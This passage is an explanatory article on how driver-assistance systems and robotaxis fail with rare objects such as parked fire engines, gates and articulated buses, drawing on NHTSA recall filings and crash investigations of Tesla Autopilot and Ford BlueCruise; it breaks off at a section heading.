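# Field failures and recalls traced to rare object types in driver assistance and robotaxis

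## How driving systems handle objects and how their failures become public

Driver-assistance systems and robotaxis use sensors and software to steer, accelerate and brake. A person behind the wheel supervises a driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, while a robotaxi carries passengers with no human driver responsible for it. Both spend nearly all their time among ordinary cars, pedestrians and cyclists, and their developers have plenty of data on those. Rare object types are the kinds of road user, vehicle, barrier or animal that these systems encounter far less often. Parked fire engines, articulated buses, chains across driveways, kangaroos and school buses with their stop arms out have each figured in a documented failure. It is hard to establish whether testing before release could have caught these failures, because companies and regulators write the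 public documents to settle whether a product has a safety defect and what the remedy is.

### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), 30 metres behind a saloon car, when the traffic light ahead turns red and the saloon starts to brake.

The robotaxi's cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that times the reflections of laser pulses) produce new readings many times a second. The first step is detection, in which a neural network trained on labelled examples marks part of the image, or a cluster of laser points, as a possible object and gives it a confidence score. The software discards candidates that score below a threshold, because a car that braked for every shadow would cause rear-end collisions. The saloon looks like many of the training examples, so it scores well above the threshold.

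The software then needs the saloon's distance. Radar and lidar measure it directly. A camera cannot, so the software estimates it from cues such as apparent size. An object of true width *W* that spans *w* pixels is roughly *f* × *W* / *w* away, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. For a saloon, 1.8 metres is a reasonable value of *W*. If the object were half as wide as the software assumed, the formula would place it at twice its true distance. Trained networks do not apply the formula explicitly, but they learn a similar relation from their training examples and can make the same error on shapes missing from those examples.

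Classification labels the object, here as a "car", and the label matters later because the software predicts different behaviour for a car, a pedestrian and a traffic cone. Tracking links the detections from successive moments into one object with a history. The software uses that history to estimate the saloon's speed and deceleration, and to keep the saloon in its picture of the road if a lorry hides it for a second. Engineers usually call everything up to this point perception.

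Prediction forecasts what the saloon will do over the next few seconds. Its brake lights, falling speed and the red signal all make it most likely to stop. Planning compares possible paths and speeds for the robotaxi against that forecast, the map and the traffic rules, and selects one. The control software then converts that choice into brake pressure. Some objects also impose a rule on the traffic around them. A school bus with its stop arm out requires other drivers to stop even if the bus does not block their lane, so a system that perceives the bus correctly and steers clear of it can still break the law by failing to stop.

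If a robotaxi is following 30 metres behind a saloon, both travelling at 15 metres per second, and both brake equally hard, the robotaxi uses up the whole gap if it starts braking two seconds after the saloon. Late detection, an overestimated distance or a wrong forecast that the saloon would drive on can each cause that delay. The crash looks the same from outside, but each fault needs a different repair and a different test to reveal it. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, describes a case in which the software perceived both sections of an articulated bus but braked too late because it wrongly predicted the bus's motion.

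Some newer systems use one large network trained to turn camera images into a driving path, and the steps within it have no clear boundaries. Separating the steps is still useful for describing errors, and companies do so in their own filings.

### Who has to catch the error

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates both driver-assistance systems and robotaxis. It takes its categories from SAE, the engineering society whose scale of driving automation runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot are Level 2. According to NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a Level 2 system can control steering and speed simultaneously, but the human driver "must remain fully and continuously engaged in the driving task". At Level 3, the driver must be ready to take over when the system prompts them. Robotaxis are Level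 4, which means the system does all the driving within certain limits and the people inside are passengers who need not be involved. NHTSA groups Levels 3 to 5 together as automated driving systems (ADS), and it counts a prototype as an ADS even when a safety operator is on board.

If a Level 2 system fails to register a fire engine, the driver is supposed to brake. A crash therefore requires both the software and the driver to fail, and the manufacturer can argue that only the driver was at fault. It can also sell a system with known weaknesses and warn of them in the owner's manual. A robotaxi company has no driver to fall back on, so if its system can't handle an object type well, its main option is to avoid that object by narrowing the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system may drive. This works for motorways or heavy snow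 but works poorly for a chain or a bus, which can turn up on any city street.

### Why an average hides a rare type

Before a release, developers test new software on real roads, in simulation and on recorded drives, in a large number of encounters. A slice is a subset of these encounters that share a feature, such as all those with gates, or all those with gates at night. Slice coverage is the extent to which testing before release included the slices that matter for safety and scored each one separately.

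An invented example shows why the separate score matters. A developer runs 100,000 test encounters, 50 of which involve a gate, and the software fails 20 of those. The failures lower the overall pass rate by only 20 / 100,000, or 0.02 percentage points, but the pass rate on gates is 30 / 50, or 60%. Someone who saw only the overall figure would have no reason to delay the release, but would probably not send the car to a gated car park after seeing the pass rate on gates.

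The average can even move the wrong way. Suppose that the 20 gate failures are new, and that the same update repairs 40 failures elsewhere:

| | Earlier software | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 99,950 encounters without gates | 100 | 60 |
| Failures in 50 encounters with gates | 0 | 20 |
| Overall pass rate | 99.90% | 99.92% |
| Pass rate on gates | 100% | 60% |

The update improves the overall figure but introduces a regression for gates, meaning a failure in a situation that earlier software handled.

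If the test mix matches the traffic, the overall pass rate reflects how often the car will fail, and a team with limited time may do more good by fixing a common fault than a rare one. But unless someone weights failures by severity, a scraped gate and a struck pedestrian count the same. Failures are also spread unevenly. Every car on the same software version has the same weakness, and a robotaxi whose usual pick-up point is behind a gate will encounter that gate daily.

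Scoring a slice gives an imprecise result when the slice is small. With 50 cases, an observed pass rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 46% to 72%. Even if all 50 cases pass, the true failure rate could be nearly 6%. Developers therefore need enough cases of each rare type, which they have to search for, stage on a test track or simulate.

### How a failure enters the US record

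Incidents often first become public through crash reports. NHTSA issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021 and has amended it three times. The current version, in effect since 16 June 2025, requires the companies it lists to report certain crashes on US public roads if the system was running within 30 seconds before impact. They have five days to report a crash in which someone was killed or taken to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle struck a person outside a car, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, the five-day limit also applies if a vehicle needed towing. Companies must report less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly if the expected property damage exceeds $1,000, or even if the damage is lower when the vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or an object.

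So a robotaxi that dents a parking gate generates a report, but a Level 2 car that does the same with no injury or air bag deployment does not. A Level 2 car that hits a deer also generates no report unless the crash sends someone to the hospital or sets off an air bag, because NHTSA defines a vulnerable road user as a person. The order also leaves out near-misses. NHTSA declined to add them in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (May 2026) because of the extra burden on industry. It kept the order in its current form and announced that it plans to turn it into a regulation. The gap is large for driver-assistance systems, because whenever a supervising driver brakes in time for something the software missed, the failure does not appear in the federal crash data.

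NHTSA calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" and does not intend it for comparing companies. It expects about 3,700 initial reports a year on Level 2 systems and about 5,400 on automated driving systems, but the web page that carries the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, gives no mileage to compare with those counts. NHTSA also warns there that manufacturers may never learn of some Level 2 crashes, because most of the cars are privately owned and some record little data. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields of each report confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. A reader may therefore learn what the car hit but not how the system came to hit it.

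NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) examines these reports together with consumer complaints, manufacturers' data and press accounts. If it suspects a safety defect, it can open a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage, and typically sends the company a list of questions. If it still suspects a defect after that, it moves to an engineering analysis, whose steps include component tests, vehicle inspections, surveys and letters to peer manufacturers, according to older NHTSA slides. A recall query is a separate kind of investigation that checks whether an earlier recall covered enough vehicles and whether its remedy worked.

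NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target times of eight months for a preliminary evaluation, 18 for an engineering analysis and eight for a recall query. In *NHTSA ODI Final Report* (2023), the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) had missed its timeliness goals. Motor1's *Feds Fault NHTSA On Failure To Meet Deadlines For Safety Investigations* reports that ODI missed them in 33 of the 35 investigations that the auditors sampled from 2018 to 2021. A robotaxi company may release many software versions during one investigation, so the version on the road when ODI reaches a finding may differ considerably from the one that crashed.

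Most recalls happen without a formal investigation. In 2019 NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls of all kinds with only 88 formal investigations, according to its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), often because manufacturers agreed to act after informal discussions. In every case the manufacturer files a Part 573 report, named for the part of federal regulations that requires it. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2018) sets the deadline at five working days after the manufacturer or the agency determines that a defect is related to safety. That determination may come months or years after the crash.

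### A recall without a workshop

In an ordinary recall the manufacturer writes to owners, who bring their cars in for a free repair. NHTSA treats driving software as motor vehicle equipment, so a software fault can lead to a recall just as a faulty brake hose can. But a robotaxi company usually owns every affected car and can replace the software itself, sometimes before it files the recall. Cruise's car ran into the bus on 23 March 2023. The company installed new software across its fleet on 25 March, decided on a recall on 29 March and filed on 3 April, noting that it had never offered the cars for sale and had no owners to notify. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, finished its update more than four months before it filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), on collisions with gates and chains.

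A recall of this sort is a dated public statement that certain software versions had a safety defect and that a later version has replaced them. It does not take cars off the road. Headlines about a robotaxi "recall" can therefore suggest that a hazard is still on the streets when the company has already changed the software, though few outsiders can check whether the change worked. The duty to file is open to argument, because Part 573 covers vehicles and equipment that have moved "beyond the direct control of the manufacturer", which describes a customer's car better than one the company operates itself. Cruise called its report voluntary, whereas Waymo gave its regulatory reporting obligations as the reason for its recall.

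### What the filings leave out

Both companies entered "NR", for "not reported", in the field for the cause of the defect. Cruise's description of the defect still explains which forecast went wrong and under what conditions. Waymo's description attributes the collisions to how its system detected or responded to the barriers, which leaves open whether perception or planning was at fault. Neither report includes test results, the number of articulated buses or gates the software encountered in testing before release, or the score that would have blocked the release.

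The regulation explains much of why test results are missing. For a defect, NHTSA requires a chronology of the events that led the manufacturer to its determination. It requires test results only when a product fails to comply with a federal safety standard, and no federal standard yet sets how well an automated driving system must drive. The first may be some years away. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a three-year, $5 million consortium, announced in July 2026, that will gather data for such standards. Investigation files hold more because NHTSA publishes its questions and the companies' correspondence, but it first removes confidential business information, and a company is likely to regard its internal test scores as confidential. Any claim about a company's testing therefore has to be inferred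 from the failure itself, and missing test results are not evidence that the company did not test.

How much such inference can establish depends first on whether the developer already knew about the object type. If earlier crashes, complaints or its own logs had shown that the software handled gates poorly, the developer already knew to test for them, and the remaining questions are how many gate cases the tests included and how the developer scored them. A milder judgement is fair if no one had encountered the object type before.

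Many failures also need a combination of object type and situation, such as a particular vehicle in a particular position at night. A system can therefore do well in tests of an object type even if none of them covered the dangerous combination. Twenty object types in four kinds of light, three kinds of weather and three positions on the road make 720 combinations. Testing each one 60 times, enough to rule out failure rates above about 5% if every test passes, would take 43,200 encounters. No developer can run all of these tests, so an incident that needed three unusual conditions at once is weaker evidence of poor testing than one that needed only an unusual object, such as a gate.

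If an earlier version of the software handled the same situation, the developer could in principle have caught the regression before release by running both versions on the same slice of test data. That comparison was not possible if no version had ever handled the situation. The company and NHTSA usually put little on record about testing. A chronology may include the fact that engineers had already identified a problem, or that they reproduced the crash in simulation afterwards. An earlier finding is direct evidence of what the company knew before the crash, while a later simulation shows only that a test was possible once someone knew what to look for.

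## Why driver-assistance systems hit stopped vehicles

Manufacturers knew that driver-assistance systems might fail to brake for a vehicle stopped in a traffic lane. Tesla warned owners about this in the Model S manual, and Ford programmed its cruise control to ignore stopped vehicles at motorway speed. Both companies could have made their cars brake more readily, but a car that brakes for every stationary object its sensors detect will also brake for bridges and road signs.

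### Radar, cameras and the car in front

A car's radar measures the change in frequency of each radio echo, which gives the speed at which the reflecting object is getting closer. To a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph), everything fixed to the ground ahead approaches at about 30 metres per second, so the software can easily identify stationary objects. It has much more trouble working out which of them are in the lane. Many car radars measure height poorly, and from 100 metres away a sign 6 metres above the road is only about 3 degrees above the horizontal. Curves also make it hard to tell whether an object is in the lane. On a bend with a radius of 1,750 metres, which a driver would barely notice, an object straight ahead at 100 metres is nearly 3 metres to the side of the car's path.

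Moving vehicles are easier to identify because their speed distinguishes them from objects fixed to the ground. Software that has tracked a vehicle while it was moving can usually keep tracking it after it stops, which is how a car on adaptive cruise control follows a queue to a halt. It is harder to identify a vehicle that was already stopped when the sensors first registered it.

A camera can help by recognising the stationary object as a vehicle, but a distant vehicle spans few pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide appears 12 pixels wide at 150 metres and 36 at 50 metres. Recognition also depends on the view resembling the training examples, which may include few fire engines parked at an angle, with a rear corner and a row of equipment doors showing.

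The car in front can also hide the obstacle until the last few seconds. If that car swerves into the next lane, the cruise control of the car behind no longer has anything to follow and speeds up towards the driver's set speed. Investigators call this a cut-out.

Higher speed makes all of this worse because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. The distances below exclude the time brakes take to build up force.

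| Speed | Gentle braking (3 m/s²) | Emergency braking (9.8 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 31 mph (50 km/h) | 32 m | 10 m |
| 45 mph (72 km/h) | 67 m | 21 m |
| 62 mph (100 km/h) | 128 m | 39 m |
| 75 mph (121 km/h) | 187 m | 57 m |

Cruise control is meant to brake gently, so at 75 mph it would have to respond to a stopped car almost 190 metres away, where sensor readings are least reliable. Automatic emergency braking, a separate function that brakes hard when a collision is imminent, can wait until the object is much closer. But it requires stronger evidence, because an unnecessary emergency stop is far more dangerous than slowing slightly when there is no need.

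### What false braking costs

A made-up example shows how hard the balance is. Suppose a car passes 100,000 signs, bridges and parked cars for every vehicle stopped in its own lane. Its radar and camera each recognise 90% of the stopped vehicles, and each mistakes 1% of the harmless objects for one. If either sensor alone could trigger the brakes, the car would brake unnecessarily at least 1,000 times for every vehicle stopped in its lane.

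If the software requires both sensors to agree, and their errors are independent, false alarms fall to 1% of 1%, or 10 for every real obstacle. But the car responds to only 81% of stopped vehicles, because a miss by either sensor blocks the response. Stricter thresholds would reduce false alarms further but cause the car to miss more stopped vehicles.

Ford gave much the same reasoning to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. According to the NTSB's report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026), Ford was concerned that its cars would mistake signs, overpasses or bridge abutments for stationary vehicles and brake suddenly in front of other traffic. Ford also argued that the software is more likely to select the wrong target at long range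 and that its approach was consistent with the rest of the industry's.

Judging whether a manufacturer struck a reasonable balance requires knowing how often each kind of error happens at a given setting. Ford's public explanation doesn't give these rates, so outsiders can follow the argument for having a threshold but can't judge the one Ford chose.

### A fire engine in the carpool lane

At 8:40 a.m. on 22 January 2018, a 2014 Tesla Model S was travelling in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California, with Autopilot on. A fire engine attending an earlier collision was parked diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights flashing. The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, published in August 2019, reconstructs the last 15 seconds before the crash from data Tesla downloaded from the car.

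The Tesla first followed one vehicle, accelerating from 9 to 18 mph, and then a second, which the driver described as a large SUV or pickup. Between seven and four seconds before the crash, the Tesla held 21 mph while the gap to the second vehicle shrank from 148 to 108 feet (45 to 33 metres). Three to four seconds before the crash, the second vehicle moved right to go round the fire engine.

The driver had set the cruise control to 80 mph about five minutes earlier, so the Tesla accelerated when it no longer had a vehicle to follow. It detected a stationary object only 0.49 seconds before impact, when it sounded a warning and displayed another on the instrument panel. The emergency braking never activated, and the car hit the fire engine at about 31 mph. The fire engine was empty, and the driver reported no injuries.

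At that speed, a car covers about 7 metres in 0.49 seconds, and even an emergency stop would have needed 10. But the Tesla was roughly 35 metres from the fire engine when the lane ahead cleared, assuming it accelerated steadily over the last three seconds. Gentle braking from 21 mph takes about 15 metres, so the car had room to stop comfortably and the late reveal cannot be the whole explanation. The manual warned that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle after a cut-out, especially above 50 mph, but the Tesla never exceeded 31 mph in those final seconds.

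Tesla told investigators that its emergency braking needed the radar and the camera to agree, and that "complex or unusual vehicle shapes" could delay or prevent the system's classification of a vehicle as a threat. The NTSB had no camera data, so it could not determine whether the camera missed the fire engine, recognised it late or disagreed with the radar.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause focuses on supervision, citing the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, his use of it contrary to Tesla's warnings, and a design that let him disengage from driving. Autopilot used force on the steering wheel to measure attention, and it had detected the driver's hands for only 78 seconds of the 29 minutes it was on. In the last 13 minutes 48 seconds before the crash, it displayed four alerts telling him to put his hands on the wheel.

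Fortune (2019) reported Tesla's reply that drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance". That claim is about an average over billions of miles, so even if it is right, it doesn't show how the car handles a stopped fire engine.

### Ford's speed threshold

Ford's BlueCruise steers and controls speed on mapped motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel, and a camera checks whether the driver is watching the road. The system relies on its adaptive cruise control to slow for traffic.

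Ford programmed that cruise control to "inhibit any response to reported stationary objects" at 62 mph or more because of possible false detections at long distances, according to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025). The NTSB puts the threshold at above 65 mph. Neither agency explains the difference, but it doesn't matter for the two fatal crashes because both cars were travelling at over 70 mph. The NTSB adds that Ford counts an object as stationary if the sensors have never interpreted it as moving.

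The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but it did not mention that the car would not slow for stationary vehicles when traveling above the threshold speed. A driver could have wrongly concluded from experience that it would, because the same car might brake for a stopped vehicle at 50 mph.

The threshold applied only to the cruise control. According to the manual, emergency braking worked for moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed. But Ford representatives told the NTSB that at high speed and at night, they would not expect current systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake.

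### San Antonio and Philadelphia

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using hands-free BlueCruise hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph and did not brake. A car further ahead had swerved round the Honda, but the NTSB concluded that this was not a cut-out, because the Ford was at least five seconds behind that car and had a clear view for about 12 seconds.

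The Ford's driver was looking mostly at the navigation screen. The module that would have recorded what the sensors detected saved no data from the crash, possibly because it lost power, so no one can establish whether the car detected the Honda.

Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, another Mach-E using hands-free BlueCruise was travelling at about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford struck the Elantra and killed both drivers. This time the module did record the last two seconds:

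| Seconds before impact | Approximate distance to the Elantra | Vehicle ahead in the Ford's log |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 | 64 to 57 m | A moving vehicle about 71 m ahead and 5 m to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | 51 to 19 m | None |
| 0.4 | 13 m | A stationary vehicle, confidence 0 out of 5 |
| 0.2 | 6 m | A stationary vehicle, confidence 0 out of 5 |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. Emergency braking required a confidence of 5, and the forward camera never detected a threat. The NTSB thinks the late detection came from the radar alone. The software requested a driver warning in the last 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help. If the brakes had applied their full force 0.4 seconds before impact, the Ford would still have hit the Elantra at about 60 mph.

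The log covers only the vehicle that the software had selected as the one ahead. It would therefore be blank if no sensor detected the Elantra, and also if the radar detected it but the software discarded the detection.

### The findings and the open investigation

The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. The San Antonio driver was distracted, and the Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using her phone. In San Antonio, the NTSB also listed the inability of Ford's system to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, it instead cited excessive speed and the way Ford had combined its speed-limiting function with BlueCruise, which allowed the driver to go that fast.

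The NTSB recommended that Ford keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, restrict how far drivers can exceed the speed limit, and improve its monitoring of drivers' attention. It did not ask Ford to remove the threshold for stationary objects. It asked the Transportation Department for guidelines that set maximum speeds for driver-assistance systems according to what they can handle. AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* quotes Ford as promising to seriously consider the recommendations.

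NHTSA opened a separate preliminary evaluation on 25 April 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 17 January 2025, covering an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024. Besides the two fatal crashes, NHTSA had identified four frontal collisions with stopped or slow vehicles or other stationary objects. Two involved Mach-Es with BlueCruise, and two involved other Fords with a hands-on system.

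NHTSA had also collected 2,004 reports of non-crash incidents from Ford and vehicle owners. The reports concern many kinds of problems, but NHTSA found a trend of cruise control failing to respond to stopped or slow vehicles, often leaving the driver to brake hard. Ford did not immediately learn of even the fatal crashes. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, when its staff read the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, from the NTSB.

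NHTSA asked Ford for more data in *Information Request ID EA25001-01*, sent on 18 June 2025. Ford replied on 6 August and later amended some of its answers. NHTSA was still investigating when the NTSB published its findings in 2026, and NHTSA's 18-month target for an engineering analysis ran out that July.

Ford says its safeguards worked as designed and most incidents came from inattention or misuse, according to Jacobs in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*. The NTSB's findings are compatible with that account. But if the design leaves stopped vehicles to the driver, its safety depends on drivers paying attention. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* reports that confidential Ford documents from 2018 and 2019, before the launch, described test drivers who stopped watching the road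 or did not respond to warnings to take over. Ford says it then improved the displays and alerts.

### Rarity, filtering or light

A system might miss a stopped vehicle because that type of vehicle was rare in the training data, the software is designed to discard stationary objects, or poor light or glare degraded the image. These causes can act together, and the evidence for them differs from crash to crash.

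The Culver City crash best fits the explanation that the object type was rare. Tesla has named unusual shapes as a difficulty, and a diagonally parked fire engine is one. But Tesla was describing the system in general, and it has not published how many fire engines its training data contained. Rarity of type explains the Ford crashes poorly, because the Honda CR-V and the Hyundai Elantra are common cars. It was unusual for one to be stopped in a live motorway lane at night, so a developer who tested only by vehicle type would have missed the dangerous combination.

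The evidence for filtering is strongest for Ford, whose cruise control would not have slowed for either car at those speeds even with perfect detection. That limit doesn't explain why the emergency braking did not activate. In Philadelphia, the logged confidence of 0 suggests a problem with the sensors or with how the software combined their signals. No public document shows that Tesla applied a similar speed threshold, and Ford's would not have applied at the Tesla's speed of 21 to 31 mph. The Tesla may have discounted a stationary radar echo until the camera confirmed it. This is an inference, but it would be consistent with its emergency braking, which required the radar and camera to agree.

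Poor light may have contributed to the Ford crashes. NHTSA lists insufficient light among the system's limitations, and Ford's manual warned about vehicles without tail lights at night. The Philadelphia crash happened between two street lights in near darkness. But the road in San Antonio was lit, and the Honda probably had some of its lights on. Without a comparable approach in daylight, it is impossible to separate the effect of darkness from that of speed.

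Flashing lights, unlike darkness, could overexpose part of an image in one frame and leave it dark in the next, so that a detector recognises the vehicle only intermittently. The fire engine had its emergency lights on and the Honda's hazard lights were probably flashing, but investigators had no camera data from either crash, so the crash records cannot show whether flashing affected detection. Testing this would require filming the same vehicle at the same distance with its lights off, steady and flashing, and comparing the detector's scores.

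### What the public tests covered

The safety ratings available when Ford built these cars relied on tests at speeds too low to expose the problem. For a stopped vehicle ahead, NHTSA's rating programme tested emergency braking at up to 25 mph and warnings at up to 45 mph. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, also tested only up to 25 mph, and the European programme Euro NCAP up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in all three, at speeds where its cruise control still responded to stationary vehicles and its emergency braking had more time.

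Euro NCAP now assesses cruise control approaching a stationary vehicle at up to 130 km/h (81 mph). From September 2029, most new light vehicles in the US must meet a federal emergency-braking standard that requires them to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including in the dark. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes must activate, but the standard does not specify how much they must slow the car.

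Braking can reduce the risk of serious injury even when it doesn't prevent a crash. The NTSB calculated that a car at 62 mph has to start braking about 146 feet (45 metres) from a stopped vehicle to avoid it. A car at 74 mph that brakes equally hard from the same point hits the vehicle at about 39 mph. By one study's estimates, slowing from 74 to 39 mph before impact reduces the risk of a serious or fatal injury from about 76% to under 1%.

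## NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot and emergency vehicles

The crash in Culver City was the earliest of eleven that led NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021. In each crash, a Tesla hit one or more vehicles at a scene where emergency crews were already working. When NHTSA closed the case in April 2024, its finding concerned drivers. By then, Tesla had recalled more than two million cars to change how they warn and monitor drivers. The remedy did not address how well the cars recognise fire engines.

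### Eleven crashes

According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021), the notice that opened the evaluation, the crashes happened in nine states between January 2018 and July 2021, injured 17 people and killed one. The evaluation covered an estimated 765,000 cars. Most of the crashes happened after dark, at scenes that crews had marked with flares, cones, an illuminated arrow board or the lights of their vehicles. NHTSA confirmed that every car was using Autopilot or Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, the part of Autopilot that controls speed, as it approached the scene.

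Krisher (2021), in *Tesla Autopilot hit with probe for crashing into first-responder vehicles*, described the subject of the investigation as a system that "has trouble spotting parked emergency vehicles". NHTSA planned a broader assessment of how Autopilot detects and responds to objects, the conditions in which it works, and how it monitors and enforces the driver's attention. The investigation therefore covered driver attention from the start, even though NHTSA had chosen the crashes by what the Teslas hit.

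In the following weeks, NHTSA asked Tesla and twelve other manufacturers for data on their Level 2 systems. By the time it wrote to Tesla on 31 August, NHTSA (2021) knew of a twelfth incident. On 12 October it sent Tesla another letter, about software updates intended to help its cars detect emergency lights in the dark. Tesla had evidently decided by then that emergency vehicles needed a specific software change. It presumably tested that change on scenes with emergency lights, but NHTSA's published findings do not give the size or result of any such test.

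### Sixteen crashes in closer detail

NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, on 8 June 2022, and raised the estimated number of cars covered to 830,000. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) explains how eleven crashes became sixteen. Investigators removed a crash in Laguna Beach, California, because the Tesla had hit an unlit vehicle parked out of traffic. They added six others, three of which had happened after the evaluation opened. Some of the six involved crash attenuator trucks, maintenance vehicles with a rear cushion that protects road workers. The count of "emergency vehicle crashes" therefore depends on which vehicles and circumstances investigators include.

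All sixteen crashes happened on controlled-access highways. In those with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. NHTSA does not give the speeds or the number of videos. At 70 mph, a car covers about 250 metres in eight seconds and needs about 160 metres to stop with gentle braking, so a driver watching the road at that speed could have stopped without an emergency manoeuvre.

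The eight seconds are based on what a person could see. A camera may need longer, because a truck 250 metres away spans only about 10 pixels at a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A driver at that distance would notice flashing lights long before making out the vehicle.

In most of the crashes, the car gave a forward collision warning immediately before impact, and in about half, emergency braking then intervened. This suggests that the sensors usually registered an obstacle, but too late, as in Culver City. NHTSA did not publish the moment of first detection, so it is impossible to tell whether the network recognised the vehicles late or the software discarded earlier detections.

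On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact, too late for a driver to take over usefully. These crashes still count in the federal data because the reporting order covers systems that were active at any point in the 30 seconds before impact.

Investigators had more detailed vehicle data for eleven of the sixteen crashes. None of those drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although the scenes ahead were lit. All eleven cars had registered hands on the steering wheel, which met Tesla's test of attention. Only two drivers had received an attention alert within five minutes of the crash, and four had received none during their last use of Autopilot.

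NHTSA also reviewed 191 Tesla crashes of many kinds. It excluded 85 because of outside factors, such as the actions of other vehicles, or because there was too little information. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor was that the driver did not intervene when necessary or intervened ineffectively. In about a quarter, it was the use of Autopilot where the owner's manual warned of limitations, such as on ordinary roads or in rain and snow. Detailed logs existed for 43 of the 106 crashes, and in 37 of those the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before the crash.

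NHTSA also anticipated the argument that such drivers alone were at fault. It wrote that misuse does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly when the design makes the misuse foreseeable. It reasoned that because a Level 2 system still depends on its driver, the system must also help the driver supervise.

### From 956 crashes to 467

For the final analysis, investigators reviewed all 956 crashes reported up to the end of August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. They assessed 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022 in depth, using the cars' video, event data recorders and logs. The other 510 came from one year of reports under the standing order on crash reporting. For these, investigators relied mainly on Tesla's narratives, had videos and logs for only some crashes, and assigned a level of confidence to each assessment.

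NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives these counts:

| Type of crash | January 2018 to August 2022 | August 2022 to August 2023 | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of control on a slippery road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off the steering by accident | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
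| Full Self-Driving Beta in use | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Too little information | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| All | 446 | 510 | 956 | 29 |

The first three rows add up to the 467 crashes that NHTSA kept. All thirteen fatal crashes among them were frontal collisions, the type that had prompted the case. NHTSA set aside another 489 crashes, including 75 with Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system, which can also respond to traffic lights. The table is not evidence of a trend, because one year of mandatory reporting identified more crashes than the previous four and a half years.

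For the frontal collisions, investigators estimated when the hazard would have become visible to an attentive driver and measured the time from then to impact. They had enough data to do this for 109 of the 143 collisions in the earlier set:

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. Investigators could identify what the driver did in 135 incidents. In 82% of these, the driver didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash, and in 78%, the driver didn't steer or steered less than a second before it.

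NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the case, states that an attentive driver had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity in all 211 frontal collisions. The measurements alone do not support a claim this broad, because about half of the collisions have no published timing. For hazards that appeared less than two seconds before impact, NHTSA argues only that quick action could have made the crash less severe.

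The percentages also do not measure how often drivers using Autopilot stop paying attention. The sample contains only crashes, so it leaves out drivers who looked up and braked in time. Even if drivers were alert 99.9% of the time, most of the crashes could still involve inattentive drivers. The figures do show that when the car failed to stop, the driver usually had time to stop it.

### Why NHTSA settled on the driver

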